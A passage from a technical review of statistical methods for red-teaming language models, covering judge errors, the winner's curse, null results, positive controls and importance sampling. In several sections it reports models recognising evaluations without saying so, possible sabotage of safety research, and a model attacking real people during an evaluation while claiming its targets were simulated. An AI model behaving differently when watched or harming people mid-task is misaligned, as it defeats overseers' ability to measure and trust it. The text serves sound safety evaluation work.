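In another check, Alotaibi and Ahmed re-scored accepted attacks using the instructions from two public benchmarks, but not the benchmarks' own judge models. Every attack passed. They think the most valuable addition to their study would be human labels together with a judge kept entirely out of the search.

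Attacks that sample many responses give the judge more chances to make a mistake, even if they don't learn from its scores. One attack in *A Coin Flip for Safety* tries up to 10,000 variations of each request. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate before correction for the judge's precision and the lowest afterwards.

The study recommends collecting several flagged outputs per request instead of stopping at the first. If the judge's precision is v and it has flagged K outputs for a request, the chance that at least one is real is

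1 − (1 − v)^K.

With a precision of 30%, one flagged output gives a 30% chance of a real failure, and five give an 83% chance of at least one. This again assumes independent errors. If all five outputs contain the same harmless phrase that misleads the judge, they are no stronger evidence than one.

### The winner's curse

A search can overstate its best finding even if the judge is right on average. The highest of many noisy scores usually belongs to a candidate that was both good and lucky, so that score tends to exceed the candidate's true value. Statisticians call this the *winner's curse*.

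Suppose every input in a pool causes a failure in 20% of responses, and a tester samples five responses to each. With ten inputs, there is a 6.5% chance that at least one will produce four or more failures. With 1,000 inputs, the chance is 99.9%, so the tester would almost certainly report an input with a failure rate of at least 80%, although every input's true rate is 20%.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for the size of the effect. If true values and measurement errors are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations s and e, the best-scoring candidate's score exceeds its true value on average by

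κ × e² / √(s² + e²),

where κ is the expected largest of as many standard normal draws as there are candidates. It is 1.03 for four candidates, 1.77 for 16 and about 3.24 for 1,000. If true severity and measurement error both have a standard deviation of one point, the best score is too high by about 0.7 points with four candidates, 1.3 with 16 and 2.3 with 1,000. Half of the winner's apparent lead over the average candidate is then luck.

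Hu and Tang tested this on language models that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept a new version if it scored better on a fixed set of test questions. They then measured the final instructions' accuracy on 600 other questions. When 16 questions were used to choose between versions, the final score on those questions was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than the accuracy on the 600, and with 256 questions the gap was 1 to 5 points. The experiments used the same rule as searches for harmful behaviour, keeping whatever scored best, but they were not searching for such behaviour.

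*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026) gives more ambiguous evidence. It compares an adaptive optimiser with random search for finding reward functions for a learning agent on simple grid-world tasks. Each method tried 120 reward functions and scored them by how well the agent learned in three training runs per task. Metoyer then tested the three best functions from each method in ten fresh runs per task.

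On the fresh runs, the optimiser's three finalists scored 0.10 to 0.18 lower than they had during the search, on a scale from 0 to 1, while the random search's three finalists scored 0.02 to 0.11 higher. Every optimiser finalist had been ahead of every random search finalist during the search, and the fresh runs reversed that order.

The winner's curse could explain why the scores of the optimiser's finalists fell. But the random search's finalists were also the best of 120 noisy scores, so the same effect should have lowered their scores too. Metoyer's competing explanation is that the fresh runs used different random seeds, some of which may have been easier. The study tested neither explanation.

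### Re-judging by a panel

*AdversaBench* (2026) notes that testers using only one judge cannot see when it drops real failures or inflates their number. Its pipeline uses three judges and a fourth to settle disagreements.

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* provides the most detailed evidence on what such a check changes. A fast judge steered the attacks and flagged possible failures, and a panel of five judge models from different companies then re-examined the flagged outputs. The panel confirmed 3,217 of 6,840 (47%) by at least four votes.

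The share varied greatly between campaigns. In the table, the approximate numbers of flagged outputs follow from the other two columns:

| Target model and attack | Flagged during the search | Confirmed by the panel | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, iterative refinement | about 2,150 | 333 | 15.5% |
| Opus 4.8, tree search | about 1,230 | 667 | 54.4% |
| Fable 5, iterative refinement | about 600 | 177 | 29.6% |
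| Fable 5, tree search | about 660 | 393 | 59.9% |
| Fable 5.1, persuasion | about 830 | 597 | 71.8% |
| Fable 5.1, tree search | about 730 | 685 | 93.8% |

On Opus 4.8, the steering judge scored iterative refinement as succeeding about 49% of the time, compared with 16% for tree search. After re-judging, the rates were 7.7% and 8.5%. Iterative refinement's initial rate may have been so high because it could run for up to 12 rounds in eight parallel streams and stopped at the first flagged response, which gave the judge many chances to raise a false alarm.

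The result also depends on how many judges must confirm a failure. The strictest judge confirmed 20.0% of the flagged outputs and the most permissive 66.5%. Under tree search and persuasion combined, Opus 4.8 had a higher failure rate than Fable 5.1 when one vote was enough (10.4% against 9.9%), but a lower rate when four were required (5.8% against 8.2%). An earlier version of the study used three judges, one of which confirmed almost everything, so a single vote effectively decided the panel's result.

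A panel of judges cannot correct mistakes that its members share. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found several kinds of harmful request on which the judges agreed almost unanimously but consistently contradicted the human labels.

### What new judgements can and cannot repair

Drawing fresh responses to the best inputs removes the lucky results behind the winner's curse. Hu and Tang found that 64 questions never used in the search were enough to remove the average bias from the reported improvement, although individual estimates were still off by about 6 percentage points. The bias returns if testers use the fresh results to choose a new winner.

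Fresh responses do not help if the judge misreads the same kind of output every time. Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*, tested their trained attackers on new samples but used the same judge for training and the final score. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), choosing the best of 16 computer programs by a judge's score inflated the scores relative to unit test results, even without any training. A final judge that played no part in the search avoids this problem to the extent that its errors differ from the first judge's.

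Human labels can reveal mistakes that all the judges share, but people also need to label outputs that the judge marked as harmless. Labels on flagged outputs alone measure precision but don't measure how many failures the judge missed. *SynChain* (2026) describes a suitable check of a judge for attacks on computer-using agents. The researchers sampled 100 records regardless of the outcome and hid the judge's verdicts from the human reviewers. The reviewers agreed with the judge on 96 records, and the other four were false alarms.

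Finding missed failures is harder when they are rare. In the example with 10,000 outputs and a 1% false-positive rate, the judge marks 9,811 outputs as harmless, ten of which are real failures. A random sample of 200 of these outputs has a 19% chance of including any of the ten. Sampling more heavily among borderline scores improves the odds if the missed failures tend to score near the threshold.

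Reviewers also need to read whole responses. In a small manual check of confirmed failures on Fable 5.1, Franco found that about a fifth began with a refusal, a defensive remark or an educational framing. Most of these still provided the harmful content.

These checks cannot recover a failure that the search never produced. In the example with sources A and B, relabelling every output of the steered search would reveal its 2.5 real failures on average, but not the ten more that an even split would have produced. Testers have to run new tests to look for those, either by repeating part of the search with a different steering judge or by reserving some tests that no judge's score can redirect.

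## What a search that finds nothing shows

Reproducing a failure proves that it exists, but a search that finds nothing does not prove that there is no failure. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) describes this asymmetry for searches that reword a text to change a classifier's answer. An unsuccessful search rules out a successful rewording only if the wordings it tried cover the possible ones closely enough. Testers of language models can rarely guarantee such coverage, so they have to treat a null result as statistical evidence. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely the search was to find the failure if it existed.

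### The rule of three

The simplest case is a set of n independent tests from the reference distribution, all of which a model with failure rate p passes with probability (1 − p)^n. If none produces a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this probability is 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 520 tests, the size of a widely used set of harmful requests called AdvBench, the bound is 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. For 2,100 tests, it is 0.14%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so the bound for n tests is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who had treated more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication.

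A failure rate below the 0.57% bound can still matter. A model that fails once in 1,000 responses has a 59% chance of passing all 520 tests. Testers would need 2,995 tests to reduce that chance below 5%.

The bound means that if the failure rate were higher than 0.57%, the tests would have had a less than 5% probability of finding no failures. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below 0.57%. To say how probable a given rate is, testers also need a *prior*, a distribution describing what they believed about the rate before the tests.

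Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, show how much the prior matters. In their example, 167 patients receive a new contrast agent for medical imaging, and none has a serious reaction. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the reaction rate. But the old agent caused reactions in only 0.15% of patients, and a doctor might expect the new one to be similar. With a prior based on that expectation, the doctor can be 95% sure that the rate is below 0.11%, about a sixteenth of the rule-of-three bound.

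An AI model's previous version may be a poor guide to the new one, even though it is the obvious counterpart to the old drug. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) concludes that robustness can rise or fall between versions, and by different amounts for different kinds of harm. It therefore advises against applying an old assessment to a new release.

### How far a null result should shift belief

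Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures a null result by how strongly it favours one hypothesis over another. Suppose the target model is either unsafe or acceptable. Let q₁ be the probability that one test finds a failure if the model is unsafe, and q₀ the probability that it finds one if the model is acceptable. An acceptable model may still fail occasionally, so q₀ need not be zero. The *likelihood ratio* of n independent tests without a failure is

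Λ = P(no failures | unsafe) / P(no failures | acceptable) = ((1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀))^n.

The new odds that the model is unsafe are the earlier odds multiplied by Λ. If Λ is 1, the odds stay the same, and if it is near zero, they become much lower. Kaur measures the strength of the evidence in bits, where each bit halves the odds.

Suppose an unsafe model fails on 1 prompt in 1,000 and an acceptable one fails half as often. After 520 prompts without a failure, the likelihood ratio Λ is 0.77, which is 0.38 bits of evidence that the model is acceptable. A tester who began with even odds should lower the probability that the model is unsafe from 50% to about 44%. If the two failure rates were 1% and 0.5%, the same result would provide 3.78 bits and lower the probability to about 7%.

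The number of tests a team needs rises roughly in inverse proportion to the failure rate. The table gives Kaur's figures, again with an acceptable model failing half as often as an unsafe one:

| Failure rate of an unsafe model | Tests for a 95% chance of at least one failure | Tests to halve the odds that the model is unsafe | Tests to cut those odds a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 138 | 915 |
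| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 1,386 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 13,862 | 92,097 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 138,629 | 921,028 |

The amount of evidence needed depends on how harmful a mistake would be. A regulator might consider releasing an unsafe model a hundred times worse than delaying an acceptable one. If it starts with even odds that the model is unsafe, it should require enough evidence to reduce those odds a hundredfold. This is feasible for failures that occur once in 100 tests but very expensive for those that occur once in 10,000.

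Kaur also concludes that when the two rates are 1% and 0.5%, a null result on 520 prompts is stronger evidence than a single failure. The arithmetic is correct, but the comparison is easy to misread. An unsafe model would fail on about five of the prompts and an acceptable one on two or three, so a single failure also favours the acceptable model, though less strongly than no failures would. If one occurrence of the failure would be intolerable, the tester should ask whether the model can produce it at all, and one reproduced failure is enough to show that it can.

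These figures apply only to inputs like the ones tested. Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark with 9,089 real user queries. On a word-based similarity scale from 0 to 1, the benchmark prompts averaged 0.18 with each other but only 0.057 with the real queries. The benchmarks therefore do not represent ordinary use, although they might still represent real attacks.

### A campaign counts as one test

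The same formula works for an adaptive search if q₁ and q₀ are the probabilities that a whole campaign finds a failure. Suppose a search finds a failure in 90% of campaigns against unsafe models and 10% of campaigns against acceptable ones. If one campaign finds nothing, Λ is 0.1/0.9, or 1/9, which corresponds to 3.17 bits of evidence. A fixed test set would need about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence about a failure rate of 1 in 1,000.

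If the search instead finds failures in 85% of campaigns against acceptable models, Λ is 0.1/0.15, or 2/3, and one null result provides 0.58 bits. Five null results provide 2.92 bits, less than one provides when q₀ is 10%. The success rate against unsafe models is 90% in both cases, so Kaur argues that an attack success rate alone cannot show how much evidence a null result provides.

| q₁ | q₀ | Bits from one null result | Bits from five null results | Chance that an acceptable model passes five campaigns |
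|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 3.17 | 15.85 | 59% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 2.32 | 11.61 | 3% |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.58 | 2.92 | 0.008% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.85 | 4.24 | 59% |

The last column shows a problem that isn't apparent from the number of bits. With a q₀ of 0.85, an acceptable model would pass all five campaigns only about once in 13,000 attempts, so testers would almost never obtain those 2.92 bits. If they did, they should first check whether the search or the judge had stopped working.

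Kaur works for APIsec, a security company that could benefit from the conclusion that skilled campaigns provide more evidence than fixed benchmarks. The formulas are simple to check. But Kaur acknowledges inventing the rates in the campaign examples, so the examples do not show that any existing search is this informative.

An expert who sends a hundred probes in one campaign, choosing each based on the previous replies, has run one independent test. If an early reply leads the expert to abandon the right approach, all the later probes can miss the failure for the same reason. If a hundred independent tests find no failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the probability that a test finds one is about 3%. If one campaign finds no failure, the same bound on the probability that a campaign finds one is 95%, which is almost no information. Five such campaigns lower the bound only to 45%.

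To get a second independent result, testers have to restart the search with a different operator or random seed and no information from the first campaign. Kaur thinks the most likely misuse of the method is counting individual probes as independent tests.

Extra probes within a campaign are still worthwhile because they can raise q₁. According to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a UK government announcement from 2025, the time the institute's testers needed to find a general way round a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. A one-hour campaign might have found such a method in the older model but missed one in the newer. Testers therefore need to measure q₁ for campaigns as long as the one they report.

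### Where the two rates come from

To estimate q₁, testers need a *positive control*, a model known to have the failure. They run the whole search, including the judge, on this model several times and record how often they find the failure. Without this step, they cannot tell whether a search found nothing because the model lacks the failure or because the search doesn't work.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports a null result that illustrates the difficulty. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GPT-5 and three Claude models as research assistants at a simulated AI company, where they had opportunities to sabotage safety research. Another model played the users and tools, and could return to an earlier point in a conversation to try a different approach. An automated grader flagged some cases as possible sabotage, but human reviewers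 read a subset of them and found only false alarms.

Souly and colleagues found it hard to tune the grader because they had no confirmed case of sabotage. They also warn that the tests might miss a model with a tendency to sabotage research, because it might act only when confident it wouldn't be caught. Their result is evidence about how the four models behaved in these scenarios. But without a value for q₁, nobody can calculate how much that result should lower the probability that one of the models would sabotage research elsewhere.

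A model with a planted failure can serve as a positive control, an approach that *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) recommends for checking safety methods. However, a few runs on the control are not enough. Suppose testers find the failure in nine of ten campaigns against a control and in one of ten against an acceptable model. The estimates of q₁ and q₀ are 0.9 and 0.1, but the 95% lower bound on q₁ is only 0.61, and the 95% upper bound on q₀ is 0.39. Using these bounds instead of the estimates, a null result provides 0.62 bits of evidence rather than 3.17. With 100 campaigns against each model and the same rates, the bounds would give about 2.4 bits.

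More runs cannot correct for a control that differs from the target. If many different prompts trigger the control's failure, a mediocre search may find it 90% of the time but might have almost no chance of finding a failure that depends on one unusual combination of inputs. Testers can partly address this with controls whose failures are as rare and well hidden as the one they fear, but they have to guess how well hidden that failure is.

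In practice, searches have often missed failures because they were too weak. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences with stronger adaptive attacks than the original evaluations had used, and overturned claims of near-zero attack success for most of them.

Estimating q₀ is harder because it requires a model known to be acceptable. Testers would probably have to establish that through earlier searches, so they would need to know how good those searches were. Kaur recommends using an upper bound when no estimate is available, since a higher q₀ makes a null result weaker evidence. When q₀ is small, its exact value matters little. With a q₁ of 0.9, lowering q₀ from 0.1 to zero raises the evidence only from 3.17 to 3.32 bits.

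The value of q₀ also depends on what counts as a failure. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* found that sustained automated attacks could still reliably break even heavily tested models. If any harmful answer counts, almost every campaign will find one, and null results will be too rare to be useful. A low q₀ is more plausible for a narrowly defined severe failure, such as deleting a user's files without permission, but a null result then covers only that failure. Estimating how many other kinds of failure remain undiscovered requires different methods.

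### When the model suspects a test

A control may also react to testing differently from the target. Suppose q₁ is 0.9 on the control, but an unsafe target detects the test in half of all campaigns and then behaves well. The target's true q₁ is 0.45. If q₀ is still 0.1, a null result provides 0.71 bits of evidence, less than a quarter of what the testers would calculate from the control. If the unsafe target always detects the test, q₁ is zero and Λ is 1/0.9, or 1.11. A null result would then be slight evidence that the model is unsafe, because an acceptable model that doesn't change its behaviour under test would sometimes fail.

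Recent models often recognise tests. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Testers cannot rely on a model to mention that it suspects a test. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, the older Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions.

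Recognising a test reduces q₁ only if it changes what the model does. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2, which used measurements of the model's internal activity. In 43% of the transcripts, a judge model connected awareness of the test to a concrete choice Mythos 5.2 made. But cheema points out that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how these choices changed the results. The awareness might have hidden serious failures or affected only minor decisions.

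*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) notes that earlier research found effects that differed in size and direction across models, so testers cannot apply a standard correction. When newer models behave better in the same evaluation, the reason may be unclear. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether such an improvement came from better training or from awareness of being evaluated.

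A model's suspicion that it is in a simulation does not weaken the evidence from an observed failure in the same way. During an AISI evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reproduced the situation in simulations and found that the model often gave invalid reasons for believing that its targets were not real. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They therefore recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of a failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

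### What the independence assumption hides

Raising Λ to the power of n assumes that each campaign has an independent chance of finding the failure. A single value for q₁ can also obscure large differences between kinds of unsafe model. Bertolino and Strigini (1996) discuss the same problem for conventional software in *Acceptance Criteria for Critical Software Based on Testability Estimates and Test Results*. They define *testability*, the counterpart of q₁, as the probability that a program fails a test if it contains a fault. They consider it unrealistic to assume a single known value, because testers have at most an idea of which values are more likely.

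Suppose a search always finds the failure in 90% of unsafe models and never finds it in the other 10%, so q₁ averages 0.9. If q₀ is 0.1, one null result provides 3.17 bits of evidence, as before. But five null results provide only 2.56 bits instead of 15.85, because the models that the search can never expose pass every time. An acceptable model has only a 59% chance of passing all five campaigns. After 22 campaigns without a failure, the evidence begins to favour the unsafe hypothesis.

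As with restarts, more campaigns help only if they differ, for example in the attacking model, the judge or the way the task is presented.

Prompts in a fixed test set can also be related, because developers often write many versions of the same template. A standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the average number of prompts per group and r is the correlation between results within a group. With groups of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts contain about as much information as 153 independent ones. The rule of three then gives an upper bound on the failure rate of about 2% instead of 0.58%. Kaur warns that using the corrected number in this rule is only a rough approximation and recommends modelling the correlation directly.

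Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, study tests whose results depend on the one before. If p is the overall failure rate and λ is the probability that another failure follows a failure, the chance of passing n tests is

(1 − p) × (1 − (1 − λ)p / (1 − p))^(n − 1).

When λ equals p, the tests are independent and the expression reduces to (1 − p)^n. A system that fails once in 1,000 tests on average then has a 59% chance of passing 520 in a row. If λ is 0.9, failures come in clusters and the chance rises to 95%. If λ is 1, the system either fails every test or passes every test, and its chance of passing is 99.9% for any number of tests.

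Salako and Zhao apply the model to a target of at most one failure in 10,000 demands, used for the safety protection system at the Sizewell B nuclear power plant in Britain. In one example, the assessors are initially 60% to 83% confident that the system meets the target and allow a 5% chance that the test results are positively correlated. Salako and Zhao calculate the lowest confidence consistent with these beliefs. As tests without failures accumulate, this lowest confidence rises, peaks and then falls towards zero.

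Confidence falls because a long series of successes becomes hard to explain by luck, and the other explanations can include tests that are unrepresentatively easy or a faulty method for recognising failures. The calculation gives a worst case, so it does not mean that confidence should normally fall. Preliminary results from Salako and Zhao suggest that the effect is much weaker if assessors allow some chance that the software has no faults. That possibility is easier to defend for a simple safety system than for a language model.

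Salako and Zhao (2023) found in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* that a record with no failures can sometimes justify less confidence than a record with some. One possible reason is that a few isolated failures show that the tests can detect a failure and that failures do not always come in long clusters. A positive control can also show that the tests can detect a failure, without the target itself having to fail.

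## Estimating failure rates from a biased search

The share of tests that fail in a targeted search is a biased estimate of the model's failure rate, because the search deliberately runs inputs that look likely to fail. Testers can still estimate the failure rate if they know each input's probability of being selected and that probability was never zero.

### Checking some of the discarded inputs

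Suppose a tester has a pool of 10,000 inputs and can run only 500 tests. The tester runs the 400 inputs with the highest scores and draws the other 100 at random from the remaining 9,600. Eighty of the top 400 fail, and one of the random 100 fails.

Of the 500 tests, 81 fail, or 16.2%. But each random check represents 96 discarded inputs, so the one failure among them suggests that about 96 of the 9,600 would fail. The estimate for the whole pool is therefore 80 + 96 = 176 failures, or 1.8%, about a ninth of the raw share. The search found 81 of these roughly 176 failures, so its estimated recall for this pool is 46%.

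These estimates are rough because one failure in 100 checks is compatible with anything from 3 to about 520 failures among the discarded inputs. If none of the 100 had failed, the upper limit would still be roughly 280, by the reasoning behind the rule of three. The tester would need about 300 random checks without a failure to bring that limit below 96.

The random checks probably find fewer failures than testing the inputs ranked 401 to 500 would have, but they give the tester the only direct evidence about the other 9,600 inputs.

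A judge's mistakes matter more in the random checks than elsewhere. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless outputs, 100 checks produce about one false alarm on average. Each false alarm adds 96 nonexistent failures to the estimate, and each missed failure removes 96 real ones. Having people read all 100 of these outputs is therefore worthwhile, even if they cannot read the other 400.

### Weighting each failure by its chance of selection

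Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published the general form of this correction in 1952. If πᵢ is the probability that the sample includes input i, then

estimated number of failures = sum of 1/πᵢ over the tested inputs that failed.

A failing input with a selection probability of 1/96 appears in one sample out of 96 and counts as 96 failures when it does, so it contributes one failure on average. Dividing the total of these weights by the pool size gives the estimated failure rate. To estimate average severity instead, the tester multiplies each weight by the severity of the output.

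The selection probabilities can vary with the score. In this example, the tester runs every input at the top of the ranking, one in nine from the middle and one in 80 from the rest:

| Rank | Inputs | Tests | Weight of each failure | Failures found | Estimated failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 200 | 200 | 200 | 1 | 60 | 60 |
| 201 to 2,000 | 1,800 | 200 | 9 | 5 | 45 |
| 2,001 to 10,000 | 8,000 | 100 | 80 | 1 | 80 |
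| Total | 10,000 | 500 | | 66 | 185 |

The raw share of failures is 13.2%, and the weighted estimate is 1.85%. A single failing output accounts for 43% of that estimate, so another sample could give a very different figure. Weighting removes the bias, but it leaves a large random error if failures occur among outputs the search rarely samples.

Weighting cannot correct for inputs that the search could never have selected. If testers rank the inputs and run only the top 500, all the others have a selection probability of zero. The same is true of inputs in the branches that a beam search drops, if it always drops the lowest-scoring ones. Thompson sampling chooses partly at random, so testers can calculate its selection probabilities if they record the state of the search before each test.

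When an attacking model writes the test inputs, testers may be able to calculate how likely it was to write a particular prompt, but they rarely know how likely a user would be to write it. Without that second probability, they cannot convert the attacker's success rate into a failure rate in ordinary use.

### Correcting a search that learns

The correction also works for an adaptive search of a fixed pool. Suppose the search never repeats an input and selects its next one with probability q. After that test, an estimate of the number of failures in the whole pool is

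failures found before this test + 1/q if the new input fails, or + 0 if it passes.

The second part equals, on average, the number of failures still left in the pool, so the sum is right on average at every step, regardless of earlier test results. The tester averages the estimates from all the steps.

Suppose a search of a pool of 1,000 inputs has found eight failures and selects its next input with a probability of 2%. If that input fails, the estimate of total failures is 8 + 1/0.02 = 58. If it passes, the estimate is 8. Had the failing input's probability been only 0.02%, the estimate would have been 5,008, about five times the size of the pool. The method therefore works best when the search gives high probabilities to inputs that fail and avoids giving very low probabilities to any others.

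In 2021, Jannik Kossen and colleagues proposed *active testing*, which uses a refined version of these weights. A second model predicts where the target model is likely to be wrong, and the search selects those inputs more often to estimate the target's average error with fewer labels than random selection would need. If the second model is wrong about some inputs, the estimate is still right on average but less precise.

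### Importance sampling

*Importance sampling* applies the same idea when testers draw inputs from a distribution instead of a list. Let p(x) be the probability of input x under the reference distribution, and q(x) its probability under the distribution the testers actually use. Let h(x) be 1 if the input causes a failure and 0 if it does not. With n samples from q,

estimated failure rate = (1/n) × sum of h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ).

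If the testers' search distribution q draws a failing input ten times as often as the reference distribution p would, each draw of that input counts as a tenth of a failure. The estimate is *unbiased*, meaning its average over many repetitions equals the true rate, as long as q can produce every failing input that p can.

For example, suppose each input is a single number from a standard normal distribution, and the system fails whenever the number is above 4. The failure rate is 3.2 in 100,000. Random testing would need about 3.2 million samples to estimate that rate with a standard error of 10% of its value. If the testers instead sample from a normal distribution centred on 4, half of their samples fail. They weight each failing sample x by e^(8 − 4x), and need about 450 samples for the same precision.

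The ideal distribution would produce only failures, in proportion to their probabilities under p. Every sample's weight would then equal the failure rate, so one sample would give the exact answer. Constructing that distribution requires knowing all the failures and their total probability in advance, so practical methods try to approximate it.

### An underestimate with a small error

Now suppose the system also fails when the number is below −3.5. These failures are more common than the first kind and bring the true failure rate to 26.4 in 100,000. The testers do not know about them and keep sampling around 4.

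They will almost certainly never see a sample below −3.5, because their distribution produces one only about once in 31 trillion draws. With 10,000 samples, they would typically estimate a failure rate of 3.2 in 100,000, about an eighth of the true rate, with a reported standard error of only 2%. More samples would shrink the reported error without moving the estimate closer to the true rate.

The estimate is still unbiased, because samples below −3.5 would have an average weight of about 7 billion, enough to make up the difference over an enormous number of repetitions. In any run of practical size, the estimate is too low. The testers calculate the error from the samples they have, so it doesn't account for the ones they are missing.

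Arief, Huang and colleagues proved that this is a general problem in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2021). In their theorem, a standard normal input causes a failure if it is above γ or below −kγ, where k is between 0 and 3, and the tester samples from a normal distribution centred on γ. The example above has γ = 4 and k = 0.875. As γ increases and failures become rarer, the true relative error of the estimate grows exponentially. But the estimate will very probably be close to the probability of failures above γ alone, and the error calculated from the samples will look acceptable, unless the number of samples also grows exponentially.

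*Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) compares the average squared result with the square of the average result. The ratio between them determines how many samples the tester needs. In the example, the tester would estimate a ratio of about 5.5 from the samples, when the true ratio is about 90 trillion.

Testers can use the weights to tell that the search has left inputs unexplored, but not whether any of those inputs fail. Over all samples, including those that pass, the weights p(x)/q(x) should average 1. In the example, the average over 10,000 samples is usually well below 1 because the samples have missed much of the reference distribution. However, the average would be just as low if the second region did not exist and the estimate were correct.

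The same thing happened in a simulation with two-dimensional inputs and two important failure regions. Arief and colleagues used the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly adjusts the sampling distribution towards the failures found so far. When limited to a single normal distribution, the method found only one region and underestimated the failure rate by about 50%, although its reported relative error was mostly below 5%. With a mixture of two normal distributions, it estimated the rate well. A tester who does not know how many regions exist cannot be sure how many distributions to include.

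The paper's own method, Deep-PrAE, avoids the hidden underestimate by calculating an upper bound on the failure rate. It uses earlier tests to construct a region that must contain every failure, then estimates the probability that an input falls in that region. The guarantee depends on failures being *monotone*, meaning that if one input causes a failure, every more extreme input must too. This is plausible for some physical systems, such as a car following another that brakes erratically. Prompts have no comparable order, and adding a word to a harmful request can turn an answer into a refusal.

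### When a missed region matters

An estimate can still be accurate when the search misses a region. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2021) argue in *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* that the usual standard is too strict because it requires the sampling distribution to cover every important region. They show that in many problems, covering only the most probable one is enough for an accurate estimate with a realistic number of samples.

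If the second region in the example began at −5 instead of −3.5, it would account for only 0.9% of failures. Sampling around 4 would then give an estimate about 1% too low, although the theoretical variance would still be enormous. Bai and colleagues recommend their standard when finding every region is infeasible, and consider the stricter one safer where it is practical.

Their argument is less reassuring when the search is for dangerous behaviour. Testers need to know that the region they found is the most probable one, and in the original example it was not. A region that contributes 1% of failures can also contain the most severe failure. Leaving it out would barely change the estimated failure rate but could seriously mislead anyone deciding whether the model is safe to release.

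The data leaks and file deletions described at the beginning show how this could happen with a language model. Each occurs in 1 in 10,000 random tests, so the combined failure rate is 2 in 10,000. The heuristic makes leaks ten times as common and deletions a tenth as common. Suppose the team knows the selection probabilities, weights its results correctly and runs 50,000 tests.

The team will find about 50 leaks, each with a weight of 0.1, and estimate the leak rate accurately. But it has a 61% chance of finding no deletions, in which case it would report a total failure rate of about 1 in 10,000, half the true value, with a standard error of about 14%. If it found one deletion, that deletion's weight of 10 would raise the estimate to 3 in 10,000. The weighting is correct in both cases, but the team has too little data on deletions to estimate their rate well.

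### Mixing in random samples

A common safeguard is a *defensive mixture*, which draws some of the samples from the reference distribution. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, write it as

q(x) = α × s(x) + (1 − α) × p(x),

where s is the targeted distribution and α is the share of samples drawn from it. Since q(x) is never less than (1 − α) × p(x), no weight can exceed 1/(1 − α). If half the samples are random, no failure can count as more than two. In the example with two regions, this replaces a possible weight in the billions with one of at most 2.

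The random samples do not make the missed region any easier to find than it would be in ordinary random testing. The table compares four ways to sample in the example, where the true rate is 26.4 in 100,000:

| Sampling distribution | Samples for a standard error of 10% | Typical result with 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Random | about 380,000 | 2 or 3 failures, or none in 7% of runs |
| Centred on 4 | about 9 quadrillion | 3.2 in 100,000 |
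| Half centred on 4, half random | about 670,000 | 3.2 in 100,000 in 31% of runs, usually over 20 in the rest |
| Half centred on 4, half on −3.5 | about 680 | 26.4 in 100,000 |

The defensive mixture needs more samples than random testing because half of its samples go to the less common kind of failure. In general, a mixture needs at most about 1/(1 − α) times as many samples as random testing, which limits the damage from a bad heuristic. The last row shows that knowing both regions helps much more.

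A defensive mixture still gives the wrong answer in 31% of runs, with a small reported error. Its main advantage is that the limit on the weights allows testers to calculate a reliable upper bound. Dietrich and colleagues prove that, with confidence 1 − β, the true failure rate is at most

Z + √(2V × ln(2/β)/N) + 7 × ln(2/β) × W/(3(N − 1)),

where Z is the weighted estimate, V is the sample variance of the weighted results, N is the number of samples and W is the largest possible weight. The last term allows for failures that the samples have missed. Without the random samples, W could be unlimited and the bound would be useless.

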